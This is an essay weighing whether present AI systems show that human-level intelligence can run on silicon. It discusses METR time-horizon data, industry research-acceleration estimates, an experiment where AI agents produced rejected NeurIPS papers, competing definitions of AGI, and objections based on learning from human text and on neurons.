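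METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart is easy to misread because it shows both as tenfold gains.

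In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people at all. He has a point, because a person needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a pocket calculator does almost instantly. People also recognise a friend's face in an instant, which computers could not do reliably for decades.

METR's original tasks were also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer could score every task automatically, no task involved dealing with other agents, and few required careful use of limited resources. METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgment, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models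 to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, models that carry out tasks by using a computer, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On METR's tasks, models succeed half the time at work that takes a human about a week, while on OpenAI's tasks their success rate falls to half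 at less than four hours. Real projects have vague goals and old code that few people understand.

AI is still useful in research. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it. Human researchers also remained in charge and mostly used the models as assistants, so their results don't show what the models could have done without them.

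### Two rejected papers

Few experiments have given AI systems a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if for the conference.

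They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software they ran on. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults in the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. One paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no signal inside the model could do the job, which its reviewer called "a huge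 leap".

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, although METR's November results suggest that poor judgment persists. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all of the same failures.

Most people couldn't write a good NeurIPS paper in six days either, and the original authors took months. But researchers can do this kind of work, so a machine that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks must be able to as well.

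The chips don't seem to have caused the agents' failure. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent, so they didn't run out of computing time. They gave up on good ideas too early and persisted with bad ones, as inexperienced researchers with healthy brains also do.

### Whose level is human level?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues compare AI with individual people. Erika Johnson writes for the University of California San Diego that they look for competence in many domains and depth within them, and don't require a system to be perfect, know everything or work like a brain. They also don't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his ability to move.

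They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in a 2025 experiment at the same university, people talking to the model GPT-4.5 by text took it for a human 73% of the time. The next includes performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. They think the best models have reached the first two levels and that this is enough, because we wouldn't ask more of a person.

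The rejected papers fall between the upper two levels. Writing a sound conference paper takes more than solving problems that someone else has set, but far less than starting a scientific revolution, and thousands of people do it every year. A list of achievements that goes straight from exams to revolutions can miss much of skilled people's ordinary work.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen, Belkin and colleagues, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second phrase can imply a higher standard. A person with ordinary abilities has general intelligence, but many people would call a machine AGI only if it matched human experts in nearly everything.

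The Forecasting Research Institute uses a standard of that kind in its 2026 survey of experts, where AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Present systems don't meet this standard, and no human ever has, because people who excel in one profession, such as tax law, are usually mediocre in others, such as musical composition. The threshold is sensible for forecasting AI's effect on the labour market, but a machine could fall well short of it and still be as intelligent as any person alive.

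Present AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, which makes it hard to give a single verdict on their intelligence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored only 41.4% on a benchmark of business tasks that involve several steps and applications. Live Science reports that in independent tests it also ranked lower than its predecessor on workplace tasks drawn from 44 occupations. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent but less useful in many ways. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who can solve research problems in mathematics can usually use a spreadsheet reliably.

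If human-level intelligence means matching people across the range of cognitive tasks, present AI systems don't clearly show that it can exist on silicon. They fall short mainly in open-ended work, where nobody can say in advance what a right answer would look like. Chen, Belkin and colleagues would reply that this definition demands too much, and by their standard present systems already have human-level intelligence.

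Some of the best-known sceptics of present AI systems object to their architecture rather than to silicon. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but he is trying to build a different kind of AI that would also run on computer chips. Marcus, who disputes that Astra is AGI, has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, which computers have handled since the 1950s. If they are right about the architecture, we can learn little about substrates from the failures of language models.

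### Does learning from human writing disqualify a machine?

Even if language models fully matched human performance, some people might not be persuaded that silicon can support intelligence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. On this view, neurons did the original thinking and the model only reproduces it, much as a recording reproduces a pianist's performance.

Where a system learned a skill doesn't change what carries it out. A student may learn calculus from textbooks, but her own brain does the integrals in the exam. Similarly, once developers have trained a model on text that people wrote, chips do all the processing that produces its answers.

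A record can only reproduce what the pianist played, so comparing models to records works only if models fail on anything new. Johnson calls this the "stochastic parrot" problem, after the claim that models merely recombine their training data. In two tests, AI systems did better than recombination alone would have. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed to be unfamiliar, and Astra learned their rules by playing. Kirgis and colleagues used questions that had no published answers, and the agents' papers were poor but contained a few minor findings that interested the original authors.

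People learn from human writing too. No living physicist rediscovered mechanics alone, and if relying on other people's texts ruled out intelligence, almost no scientist would count as intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses the role of written language in science and technology, and concludes that it is getting harder to consider people uniquely intelligent.

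Machines can learn some skills without human examples. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. But playing these games is a narrow skill, and each game has a clear winner. Nobody has built a machine that acquired anything like general intelligence this way.

The objection is still right about origins. Language models learned from human writing, whereas our ancestors developed language and mathematics without any writing from an earlier intelligent species. The models therefore don't show that human-level intelligence could have arisen on silicon if brains had never existed. They also provide no evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

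Present AI systems also can't serve as an independent case of intelligence, as birds and mammals partly do, because they learn from material that people produced. If a model and a person represented numbers in a similar way, that wouldn't show that every intelligent system has to, because the model might have picked it up from people. The people it learned from would also be an unrepresentative group. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, from the University of Western Australia, notes that about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

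Dependence on human text could also explain some of the failures. Published papers mostly describe what worked, and researchers seldom write down how they realised that a project was failing. A model that learns from their papers may therefore have few examples of the decision to abandon a project. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the agents were so much better at running experiments than at starting again when they needed to. Living neurons that had to learn from the same papers might have the same trouble.

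### Which claims about neurons survive?

Present AI systems show that living neurons aren't necessary for holding a conversation that people take for human, learning the rules of an unfamiliar game or solving a research-level problem in mathematics. These systems are a particular problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which relies on the claim that machines can't acquire the mastery of language that AGI requires. Today's models have become fluent largely through statistical learning, which Landgrebe and Smith expected to fail. They could reply that fluency isn't mastery, but they would have to say what a fluent machine still can't do.

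Present AI systems have weakened the general claim that only living tissue can support human-level intelligence. Suppose someone gave that claim a 50% probability, and thought machines were four times as likely to get this far if many materials can support such intelligence as they were if only living tissue can. Their probability for the claim should then fall to 20%. The factor of four is invented, and the right number depends on what people who believe the claim predicted beforehand. The results so far are not evidence against the view of someone who always expected machines to master games and mathematics but never open-ended research.

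The results don't affect claims about consciousness, since a high score doesn't show that a system has experiences. Searle could accept every number above and still deny that Astra understands the games it wins. The results also don't refute Chirimuuta's claim about the brain. Language models don't copy the brain's chemistry or reproduce everything it does, so their success can't show that copying a brain in silicon is feasible.

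A defender of neurons can still claim that certain tasks, such as judging which research is worth pursuing, need living tissue. This could be true, but the claim needs an account of what living cells contribute to that judgment. Without one, the tasks said to need neurons are just the tasks machines haven't managed yet, which in March 2026 would have included ARC-AGI-3.
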